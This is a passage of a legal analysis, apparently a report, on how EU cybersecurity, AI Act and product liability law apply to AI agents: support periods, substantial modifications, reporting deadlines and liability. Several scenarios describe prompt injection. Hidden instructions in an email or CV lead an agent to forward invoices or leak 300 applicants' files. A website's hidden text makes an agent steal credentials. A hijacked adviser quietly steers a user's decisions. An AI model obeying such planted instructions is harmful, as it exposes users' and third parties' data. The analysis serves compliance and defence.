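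An agent's own mistakes mostly fall outside the reporting duty, but not entirely outside Annex I. Article 3(37) defines a cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption "caused by an incident", and the definition of an incident does not require an attacker. A maker may therefore have to consider accidental deletion in its risk assessment. The CRA's purpose supports a narrower reading, but in practice a confirmation step before deletion protects against both mistakes and attacks.

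Article 11 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies parts of the General Product Safety Regulation to risks that the CRA does not cover, unless other EU product legislation sets specific safety requirements. The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it could matter for an agent that turns a heater up too far in someone's home, but it does not help a business whose agent has sold its stock below cost.

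For hosted agents, recital 12 confirms that NIS2 applies to cloud services, including software that customers use online. It normally covers only providers that are at least medium-sized, meaning those with roughly 50 or more employees, or with a turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million. Covered providers must manage their security risks, which includes handling vulnerabilities, and report significant incidents. The deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month match those for severe incidents under the CRA.

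However, the provider reports incidents, not weaknesses. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the provider, or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets more detailed criteria, along with detailed requirements for managing risks. If a stranger's email makes a hosted assistant forward one customer's invoices, the provider has to check the theft against those criteria, whereas the maker of an installed assistant would have to report the exploited vulnerability itself.

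Some companies have the opposite problem, because two laws cover the same server. The office assistant's conversation server is part of a product under the CRA, and its maker may also be a cloud provider under NIS2, so one break-in could require reports under both laws. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the July 2026 guidance does not resolve this overlap.

If a free library has no manufacturer or steward, nobody has to provide safe defaults, a warning about prompt injection or a remedy. A hospital that downloads the library and writes its own agent is using software rather than selling it, so under the CRA, managing the risk is left to the hospital.

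These gaps follow from the CRA's wording. The Act regulates products, ties most duties to commercial supply and defines active exploitation as exploitation by a malicious actor. Technical standards and Commission guidance cannot extend it to browser-only services or unpaid volunteers. Only legislators could do that, and they chose not to cover volunteers.

### The state of the standards

Other questions are open only because no standard covers them, and a standard could settle them without a change to the law. Annex I requires protection against manipulation and an appropriate level of security, but does not specify how many attacks a tester should try, whether the attacks must adapt to the product's defences, or which actions always need a person's approval.

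The Commission has asked Europe's three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for horizontal standards, which apply to all products, and vertical standards, which apply to particular types. According to Compliance & Risks, the main horizontal series, EN 40000, has four core parts, which a joint CEN and CENELEC working group is drafting. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for a further batch.

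At least one European standard supporting the CRA is available, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and Fermigier found no CRA standards cited there in September 2026. The EU has scheduled more standards for 30 October 2027, which would leave manufacturers six weeks to use them before the CRA applies in full.

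The CRA's list of important products has no category for agents. The nearest entries are browsers and general-purpose assistants for smart homes. A browser with a built-in agent would still be a browser and could use a standard for browsers, but an office assistant or an orchestration library will have to rely on the horizontal standards. A maker that has not applied a standard must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation.

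Even a horizontal standard referenced in the Official Journal may not cover all of an agent's risks. According to the FAQ, the manufacturer must check whether it does and develop other solutions for any risks it leaves out. If the standard covers passwords, encryption and updates but not prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email, the manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity for that risk.

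Work on AI-specific standards is further along outside the CRA. In January 2026 ETSI published EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and treats indirect prompt injection as a risk particular to AI. It can help a manufacturer design and document its safeguards, but following it creates no presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard under the CRA.

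The most useful addition would be a common way of testing agents. According to the FAQ, cybersecurity tests can give different results when repeated, and authorities may use a different method from the manufacturer's if they can justify it. A manufacturer could therefore pass its own test and fail the authority's. A standard would have to require tests that use adaptive attackers and check what the agent can still do after an attack succeeds. Only setting a maximum success rate for a fixed list of attacks would not help much, because Nasr and colleagues easily defeated defences that had done well on such lists.

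## Support periods for fast-changing frameworks

Manufacturers must test their products and remediate vulnerabilities throughout the support period. Article 3(20) of the CRA defines the support period as the time during which the manufacturer must handle the product's vulnerabilities effectively and in line with Part II of Annex I. A five-year period is easier to imagine for a router than for an agent framework, which changes much faster. LangChain's library went from version 0.1 in January 2024 to version 1.0 in October 2025, with two other major releases in between.

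### How long the period lasts

Under Article 13(8), the manufacturer sets the support period based on how long people are likely to use the product. The manufacturer must consider users' reasonable expectations, the nature and purpose of the product, and any EU law on the lifetime of such products. It may also consider competitors' support periods, the availability of the operating environment, and the support periods of third-party components that provide core functions. The support period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, in which case it must match that shorter time.

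Many products need more than five years of support. Recital 60 of the EU Regulation gives operating systems and video-editing tools as examples of software that people often use for longer. A visual builder that a company uses to run its invoicing could well belong in the same group.

The exception for shorter use is narrow. The recital's example is a contact-tracing app that people need only during a pandemic. It also mentions applications that stop working when a subscription expires. A framework's release schedule shows how often its publisher would like people to upgrade, which may be very different from how long they keep a version. Yearly releases therefore do not by themselves show that each version is obsolete within a year. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the German security company SCHUTZWERK, reports that the July 2026 guidance accepts a support period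 of less than five years only if the expected use is "demonstrably shorter". Download figures for each version and a survey of paying customers would be useful evidence.

The manufacturer must record its reasons for choosing a support period in the technical documentation, and market surveillance authorities can ask for them. Under recital 62, a group of these authorities should publish average support periods for each category of product, which would make it easy to spot a publisher that chose eighteen months while its competitors chose five years. The Commission can set a minimum support period for a category if manufacturers' choices prove inadequate.

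Article 13(19) requires the manufacturer to state the end date of the support period clearly at the time of purchase, including at least the month and year. A free download has no purchase step, so the sensible place for the date is the download page. When the period ends, the manufacturer must notify users if this is technically feasible. A visual builder can show a message on its web page. A library has no user interface, but it could write a warning to the log of the program that uses it.

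Article 13(9) requires each security update to stay available for ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later. Public package repositories usually keep old releases anyway, so this duty matters most when a publisher closes down or deletes a project.

### Version labels, service contracts and reporting

Many projects label versions "active" or "in maintenance", but these labels describe the project's plans and do not affect the support period. A service contract can give the manufacturer extra duties, such as answering questions within four hours, but it cannot shorten the support period. Security updates are free unless the product is tailor-made for one business customer and the parties agree that the customer will pay for them. Under the European Commission's FAQ, a standard product does not become tailor-made just because customers adapt it with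 plugins. An agent builder sold to 200 companies is therefore a standard product, even if each company connects different tools to it.

The reporting duty outlasts the support period, so a publisher may have to report an attack in 2034 on a version it stopped patching in 2033.

### When an update counts as a new product

Under Article 3(30), a change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. This applies regardless of the size of the change or the version number. A substantially modified version counts as a new product.

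The European Commission's March draft suggests asking whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of attacks the manufacturer had already considered. Risks that the original assessment covered do not make an update substantial. The draft has no examples about agents, but several of its software examples are close:

| Change to an agent product | Closest example in the draft | Substantial modification? |
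|---|---|---|
| A research agent that could only read gains a tool for sending mail | A dashboard that displayed machine data can now control the machines | Yes, unless the maker had assessed it in advance |
| A framework adds a calendar tool of a kind that its risk assessment covers | A messaging app adds group chat, as its maker had planned | No |
| The default model moves from the user's computer to the maker's server | File encryption moves from the user's device to the maker's server | Probably |
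| The maker switches to another model that it had already tested and documented | Encryption software switches to a stronger algorithm that it already supported | Probably not |
| An agent stops asking before it runs commands | A "remember me" login creates a risk of stolen access tokens | Yes, unless the maker had assessed it in advance |
| An agent starts asking before it runs commands | Multi-factor authentication becomes mandatory | No |

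A publisher that expects to add many tools can assess them by type from the start. An assessment of tools that read from an outside service with the user's credentials would probably cover a new calendar tool, but it would not cover a tool that runs shell commands, because that gives an attacker a new place to run code.

Wider permissions count only if the manufacturer changes the product. A customer who switches off a confirmation step through an existing setting has not changed the product. If an update switches the step off for everyone, an injected instruction can do more harm, and the manufacturer has to check whether its risk assessment accounted for that.

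A new default model is the hardest change to classify. In the encryption example, the maker had foreseen that some algorithms would become obsolete, and the replacement was already in the product. An agent's maker can also plan for new models, but it cannot assess one that does not exist yet. Its risk assessment could specify which prompt injection tests a replacement must pass and what the agent must be unable to do even if an attack succeeds. If the new model passes and the data still go to the same company, the risk has probably not increased. This is less clear when the supplier changes, because customers' documents then go to a company the original assessment may not have considered.

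Even a security update can be a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach. Suppose a maker responds to prompt injection by sending every incoming email to another company's filtering service. The filter may stop attacks, but the product now depends on an outside service that sees the customer's mail. Unless the maker had already assessed that arrangement, the update probably creates a new product.

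For a new product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, though it may reuse tests and documents for parts the update leaves unchanged. It must also reconsider the support period. According to Orrick, a substantial modification does not automatically reset or extend the period. However, SCHUTZWERK reports that each substantially modified version needs its own period, and Thomas Murray (2026), a risk consultancy, describes the final guidance the same way.

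These accounts are compatible if an update leaves the product's remaining lifetime unchanged. A security camera that will wear out in 2032 will still wear out then if it gets new software in 2030. But a framework does not wear out, and people who install a new version in 2030 may use it for as long as others used the 2028 version. The five-year minimum will therefore usually give the new version a later end date.

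### Repairing only the latest version

A publisher that released a substantially modified version every six months, each with a five-year support period, would eventually have to repair ten versions at once. Article 13(10) avoids this by letting the manufacturer remediate vulnerabilities only in the version it last placed on the market. Users of earlier versions must be able to get that version free of charge, without having to pay to adjust the hardware and software environment in which they use the old one. The manufacturer must still meet its other vulnerability-handling duties for the earlier versions, such as having a disclosure policy.

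For minor updates, recital 40 lets the manufacturer patch only the latest sub-version. A user of version 1.4.2 of a framework may have to install 1.4.3 to get a fix. The manufacturer is not responsible under the CRA for users who don't install it.

An open-source framework easily meets the condition that the upgrade is free. A company that sells an enterprise edition may not meet it if only customers who renew their contracts get new versions. The company would then have to keep repairing the old version for its other customers until the support period ends. A test release does not count as an upgrade, since recital 37 says that manufacturers should not force users onto versions released only for testing.

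The condition about additional costs is more difficult for libraries. The European Commission's draft guidance does not count normal effort, such as staff time, routine testing, changing settings and replacing outdated dependencies. It counts heavier burdens, such as buying new hardware or fundamentally changing the operating environment. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance makes the same distinction.

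LangChain's move to version 1.0 would have tested this distinction. It required Python 3.10 or later, which was normal maintenance because the Python project ended support for Python 3.9 in the same month. LangChain also moved many older functions to a separate package, `langchain-classic`, and programs that used them could often keep working once their import lines were changed. Other programs needed rewriting because the functions they called had changed.

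A publisher can argue that rewriting code takes only staff time, which the Commission does not count. But the draft refers to effort "inherent to applying software updates", and three months of reprogramming goes well beyond that. Article 13(10) also concerns the software environment in which people use the old version, which for a library includes the program that calls it. A publisher that makes large breaking changes may therefore have to keep repairing the previous version. Providing a compatibility package, as LangChain does, makes it much safer to stop.

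### A calendar for LangChain

LangChain is probably a steward of its library at most, and stewards have no support period. One could apply if an authority decided that the company monetises the library, so its release history is still relevant. LangChain released version 0.2 in May 2024 and version 0.3 in September 2024. Under the policy it published with version 1.0, version 0.3 gets security fixes until December 2026. Version 1.0 stays active until version 2.0 is released, then gets at least one more year of maintenance.

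Suppose that 1.x is still the current version in December 2027, that LangChain releases version 2.0 in June 2028 and version 3.0 in June 2030, and that both are substantial modifications. Suppose also that the company applies the same policy to each version and sets the minimum support period:

| Date | What the CRA would require | What the policy would provide |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | No support period for 1.x, which was already on the market | Full support for 1.x |
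| June 2028 | A conformity assessment for 2.0 and a support period until June 2033 | Full support for 2.0 with no end date, and maintenance of 1.x |
| 2029 | Vulnerability handling for 2.0 | Full support for 2.0; maintenance of 1.x may end in June |
| June 2030 | A support period until June 2035 for 3.0, and repairs to 2.0 unless Article 13(10) applies | Full support for 3.0 and maintenance of 2.0 |
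| 2031 | The same duties for both versions | Full support for 3.0; maintenance of 2.0 may end in June |
| 2032 | The same duties for both versions | Full support for 3.0 only |
| June 2033 | A notice to users of 2.0 that its support has ended, if feasible, and continued support for 3.0 | Full support for 3.0 only |
| 2034 to June 2035 | Vulnerability handling for 3.0 | Full support for 3.0 until a later version replaces it |

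The policy falls short in June 2028 because "until the next major version" doesn't specify the month and year when support ends. It may also fall short from June 2031 to June 2033, when the company might still have to repair version 2.0. If users can move to version 3.0 without additional costs, the policy exceeds the legal requirement, because the company could legally stop repairing version 2.0 as soon as version 3.0 was available.

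The CRA's support rules do not cover users of 1.x, even those who download it in 2028, because LangChain first offered that version before December 2027. The company could therefore postpone its first support period by continuing 1.x without substantially modifying it. According to the European Commission's draft, the company would have to be able to show an authority that none of its updates was substantial, which would be hard for a framework that regularly gains new abilities.

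The draft also required a manufacturer that substantially modified an older product to comply with the CRA in full. Orrick reports that the final guidance does not require the manufacturer to bring the entire product into compliance. This would help LangChain if it added one risky tool to 1.x, because the company could focus on the tool and the parts it affects. It would help less if version 2.0 changed most of the library.

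In October 2025 Microsoft announced its Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and limited AutoGen to bug fixes and security patches. A manufacturer that did this with a monetised framework might not be able to rely on Article 13(10), which covers later versions "of a software product". A successor with different code and a different way of building agents is arguably another product. The manufacturer would then have to repair the old framework until its support period ended.

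### Five years of support for an unsupported component

An integrator's support period covers its whole product, including components whose maintainers have promised no support. Suppose the Lisbon company places version 3 of its agent builder on the market in January 2028 and promises support until January 2033. If the volunteer in Ghent stops maintaining the file-reading library in 2029 and a researcher finds a serious flaw in it in 2030, the company still has to deal with the flaw.

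Besides disabling the affected function or replacing the library, it could write a patch itself, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The company can prepare for this in several ways:

- **Maintaining a fork.** This is practical for a small file-reading library, which one engineer can learn in a few days. An orchestration framework with dozens of dependencies is a much larger commitment, though several integrators could share the work. A company that publishes the fork and maintains it for others may become its steward.
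- **Paying for maintenance.** The volunteer or a specialist firm could agree to supply security fixes until January 2033. The company remains responsible for its product if they fail to do so.
- **Replacing the component.** This is easier if the company's own code calls the library in only one place. The replacement may be a substantial modification if it creates risks that the company had not assessed, for instance by sending files to an outside service.
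- **Shortening the expected use.** The company can choose a shorter support period only if customers will really use the builder for less time. It has to decide this before the sale, because customers buy the product with a stated end date.

The last option is the weakest. Article 13(8) lets a manufacturer consider the support periods of core components, but the volunteer's library has none. The lack of a support period is also little evidence of how long customers will use the builder. A company that cannot support a component for five years should generally choose another one.

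Support for even a monetised framework may end before the integrator's support period does. If the Lisbon company released a new product in June 2031 on version 2.0 in the LangChain calendar, it would have to support that product until at least June 2036, three years after support for version 2.0 ended. It could plan to move to version 3.0, but support for that version would end in June 2035, a year too early.

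Thomas Murray advises companies that buy software to compare the supplier's support end date with how long they expect to use the software, and to treat components that are unmaintained or have only a steward as a higher risk. A steward's security policy is of some use to a buyer, but neither kind of component has a promised support end date.

### When the provider retires the model

Providers often withdraw hosted models well before a five-year support period ends. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, announced its retirement in June 2025 and removed it from its API in January 2026. An assistant that used only this model would have stopped working less than two years after the model's release.

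A model that another company hosts is outside the product, so the CRA does not require that company to keep it available. The model's retirement is not a vulnerability in the assistant either. During the support period, the assistant's maker must handle vulnerabilities, but the definition of that period does not require it to keep every function working. Customers may have rights under their contracts or consumer law.

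The maker could argue that the assistant's expected use ends when the model is retired, which would justify a shorter support period. Article 13(8) partly supports this argument because it mentions the availability of the operating environment. The argument is convincing if the provider has already announced a retirement date, the product cannot use any other model, and the maker tells customers that the product will stop working. But most makers intend to switch to a newer model and keep their customers, so the product's expected use continues.

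The switch can also affect which versions the maker has to repair. Suppose version 4 of the office assistant works with a model on the employee's laptop, while version 5 requires a hosted model billed per request. Even if version 5 itself is free, customers would have to start paying for the hosted model to use it. That looks like an additional cost under Article 13(10), so the maker should keep repairing version 4. A small price difference between two hosted models is less likely to count, though neither the Regulation nor the draft covers charges of this kind.

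If a cloud company builds an agent product around its own model, the model service may be remote data processing and therefore part of the product. Even then, the CRA doesn't expressly require the company to run the service for the whole support period. But if the company declares five years of support while planning to switch off the only compatible model after two, an authority could reasonably ask how it arrived at the five-year period.

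## How the AI Act and product liability law add to these duties

Two other EU laws can apply to an agent that the CRA regulates as software. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bases its duties mainly on what an AI system is for, such as choosing between job applicants. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines who must pay when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. Each law treats open-source software differently, so a project that is exempt from one may be covered by another.

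### Frameworks, agents and AI systems

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. In an agent, the model performs this inference, so an orchestration library or tool library is normally a component of someone else's AI system.

The finished agent usually meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent must at least be able to process input from its environment and act on it, for instance by issuing function calls. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that most agents meet the definition. However, MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the initial views of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's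 digital chief, raised questions about whether agents always qualify.

Programs such as goose are harder to classify because they come without a model, and users connect one of their choice. But their publishers design them to work with a model and supply everything else. They are probably AI systems, since publishers could otherwise avoid the AI Act by leaving users to add the model.

The AI Act's counterpart to the manufacturer is the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. An integrator that sells an agent under its own name is therefore usually both manufacturer and provider. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer.

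Most of the provider's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment and education. A powerful model does not by itself make an agent high-risk, according to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* from AAIF, the foundation that hosts the Model Context Protocol. An agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties, but connecting it to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants brings its use into the employment area.

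If an employer makes that change to an office assistant it bought, Article 25(1) makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and set out the original maker's duties to the employer. The maker must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

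A disclaimer is less useful to a maker that wants to keep its own general-purpose assistant out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a visual builder that includes a CV-screening template would have trouble meeting that test.

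### The open-source exemption and its limits

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences (Article 2(12)). The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, systems that engage in practices banned by Article 5, or systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Article 50 applies to systems that interact directly with people, so even a harmless open-source chat agent can fall outside the exemption.

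The exemption is of limited help to frameworks, because a library that is not an AI system has no provider duties in the first place. Article 25(4) matters more for the library's publisher. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. From December 2027, a company that sells a tool library to the maker of a recruitment agent will need such an agreement. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

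Publishers who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under an open-source licence do not need an agreement. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A publisher that bundles an open general-purpose model with its framework is therefore exempt for the framework but not for the model.

Neither article mentions money, but recital 103 excludes components from the open-source exceptions if someone monetises them, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". The Commission now applies the CRA's test more narrowly, so optional paid support does not make free software commercial under that law. On a literal reading of the recital, LangChain's free library could lose the exception in Article 25(4) because of the company's monitoring service, even though the company is probably only a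 steward of that library under the CRA.

A court might not go that far, because Article 25(4) depends on the licence and a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are also milder, since they do not count optional paid services as monetisation if the model itself remains free to use. A start-up is safest if it is ready to give customers who build high-risk systems the information they need, most of which good documentation would already contain.

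The two laws can produce opposite results for the same project:

| Project | CRA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's free calendar tool library | No duties | No duties |
| A start-up's free framework with optional paid monitoring | Probably a steward | No provider duties, but perhaps a written agreement with makers of high-risk systems |
| A paid, closed-source agent builder for installation | Manufacturer | Written agreement with makers of high-risk systems, and provider duties if the builder is itself an AI system |
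| A volunteer's free agent that ranks job applicants | No duties | Possibly all the duties of a high-risk provider |
| A company's recruitment agent that customers use only in a browser | No product | High-risk provider |

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the volunteer's recruitment agent. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity under this Act too. But a provider can also put a system "into service" by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, and that definition does not mention commerce. A volunteer who sets up the agent for a local employer could well meet that definition, while one who only leaves the code in a public repository is less likely to.

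### Cybersecurity for high-risk agents

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement describes prompt injection better than most of the CRA's wording does.

A maker of a high-risk agent that is also a product under the CRA does not have to prove its cybersecurity twice. Under Article 12 of the CRA, the agent counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

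1. The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I to the CRA.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, a maker cannot rely on a general CRA assessment that ignores attacks on the model. Recital 51 of the CRA requires the risk assessment for such a product to consider any relevant risks to fundamental rights and AI-specific vulnerabilities, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

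Article 12 does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the maker must show separately that its recruitment agent ranks applicants reliably. The rule does not apply to browser-only agents because they are not products under the CRA. The Omnibus repeated the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which was meant to make it easier to find, not to change how the two laws interact.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before the CRA applies in full. A recruitment agent that goes on sale during those nine days must meet Article 15, although its maker does not yet need a CRA declaration. The simplest solution is to complete the CRA assessment early.

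Article 15 also lists attacks that providers should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this list a poor fit for agents because it concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attacker may instead use an agent to carry out a plan in many steps that each look innocent. Elsewhere they describe a hijacked financial adviser that keeps giving useful suggestions while slowly steering the user's decisions.

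The criticism is more convincing for that adviser than for a single injected instruction. A CV with a hidden command is an input designed to make the model err. The list also does not limit the general duty to resist attacks. But a provider that tested only the listed attacks, one at a time, could miss the adviser's gradual change in behaviour.

The AI Act fills part of the gap. Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 13 requires it to tell deployers about circumstances that could affect security. Hijacking an agent is foreseeable enough to be among these risks, since Gardhouse and colleagues mention a case in which hidden instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code.

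But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider also depends on the model's supplier to learn about the model's weaknesses. Deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent gets, yet their main duties are to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. The CRA partly compensates for this for installed agents by requiring secure default settings, so the customer at least starts with narrow permissions.

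### Three reporting duties

The AI Act has two reporting duties of its own, one for high-risk systems (Article 73) and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55), which are broadly the most capable models.

| | CRA, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk |
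| Who reports | The product's manufacturer | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Recipient | A CSIRT and ENISA | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 24 hours for the early warning and 72 hours for the notification, then a final report | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
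| Start date | 11 September 2026 | In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems linked to regulated products | 2 August 2025 |

"Severe" and "serious" incidents are easy to confuse. A severe incident under the CRA concerns a product's security. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction or another incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

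- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider may have to report an incident under the AI Act even if no attacker was involved. For example, if a recruitment agent illegally ranks women below equally qualified men, its provider may have to report this under the AI Act but has nothing to report under the CRA. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent, the manufacturer must report it under the CRA, even if the attacker obtains only a list of job titles and nobody suffers serious harm.

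The deadlines also start differently. Under the CRA, they run from when the manufacturer itself becomes aware. Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. An employer that waits a week before telling the provider may therefore use up about half the provider's time. A provider that is short of time can send an incomplete first report and add the rest later.

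Who receives a report can depend on who built the model. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems developed by the same company or group as the model they use. If Google built a recruitment agent on its own Gemini model, it would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that used Gemini for a competing product would report to national authorities, possibly in several countries.

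Read literally, Article 73 of the AI Act already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, unchanged. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply there is hardly anything to report on. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

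The high-risk rules also exempt systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A recruitment agent sold since 2026 could therefore remain outside Article 73 after December 2027, even though the CRA's reporting duty already covers it. Few agents will keep this exemption for long, because most gain new tools or models every few months.

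The start date for Article 55 has not changed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Article does not set a reporting deadline in days, but signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models commit to making a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Framework publishers have no duties under Article 55 unless they also provide a general-purpose model.

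### The proposed single entry point

A company that has to report one event under several laws currently files several reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online entry point for these reports, run by ENISA, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the CRA among the laws the entry point would cover, together with the NIS2 Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and laws on financial services, critical entities and electronic identification.

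The AI Act is not on that list. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE asked the legislators to add it, arguing that simplification "cannot stop at the portal".

Parliament and the Council separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package to pass them before August 2026. The rest was not yet law when those amendments entered into force in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states oppose the entry point, an EU-level system run by ENISA, because of its complexity and the risks to national security. The security concern is reasonable, since a break-in at one portal could expose reports made under half a dozen laws.

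Until legislators agree on a single entry point, manufacturers must keep using the CRA's Single Reporting Platform and the separate channels for other laws. Even then, companies would have to work out which laws apply to an event.

### A recruitment agent that leaks applicants' data

Suppose a company in Utrecht starts selling a recruitment agent in January 2028. Employers install it on their own servers, where it reads CVs, ranks applicants and answers their emails. It uses a free framework and another company's hosted model. In March, an applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the agent to attach the other applicants' files to its reply. The agent sends the applicant 300 files containing addresses, salaries and, in some cases, health information.

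The Utrecht company is the manufacturer under the CRA and the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. The employer is the deployer, and under the GDPR it is also the controller, the organisation responsible for the applicants' data. If both become aware of the leak at 10:00 on Monday 6 March, and the company releases an update on Friday 10 March that stops the agent from attaching other people's files, the deadlines are as follows:

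| Deadline | Report | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 10:00 | CRA early warning to the CSIRT and ENISA | The company |
| Thursday 9 March, 10:00 | CRA notification to the same recipients | The company |
| Thursday 9 March, 10:00 | GDPR notification to the data protection authority | The employer |
| Tuesday 21 March | AI Act report to the market surveillance authority | The company |
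| Friday 24 March | CRA final report | The company |

The CRA reports are based on the assumption that the product contained an exploited vulnerability. This is the better view, because the company let a stranger's CV control what the agent attached to its emails.

Whether the leak must be reported under the AI Act depends on whether it involved a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, but the GDPR requires only appropriate security, so a leak does not by itself prove a breach. The company should assume there was a breach here, because the leak involved 300 files and health information, and there was no technical barrier between one applicant's email and another's data. The case for a breach would be much weaker if only a phone number had gone to the wrong person.

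The company probably cannot rely on its CRA reports to avoid the AI Act report. Article 73(9) reduces duplicate reporting for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. But they must still report breaches of fundamental rights obligations, which include this leak.

The company also has to be careful with its update. The CRA requires it to remediate the vulnerability without delay, but Article 73(6) of the AI Act forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The update might not count as an investigation, but engineers usually change a system while finding out what went wrong. The company should work on a copy, keep the original version, prompts and logs, and tell the market surveillance authority about the leak before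 Friday rather than waiting until 21 March.

The framework's publisher does not have to report anything under the AI Act, but it may have to report under the CRA if the attack defeated one of the framework's own safeguards. The model's supplier is unlikely to have to report a single leak caused by the company's choice of permissions, and may never learn of it.

If the company offered the same agent only through a browser, it would still have to file the AI Act and GDPR reports, but not the CRA reports. It might also have to report under NIS2, depending on its size and the seriousness of the leak. If the leak had happened in December 2026, the company would have had to file the CRA and GDPR reports for the installed version but, in practice, no AI Act report.

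### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, which reporting a leak does not. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. The law firm Covington (2025) expects claims to increase because the Directive covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm and property damage of any amount.

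Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. A business whose assistant forwards its invoices to a fraudster therefore has no claim under the Directive.

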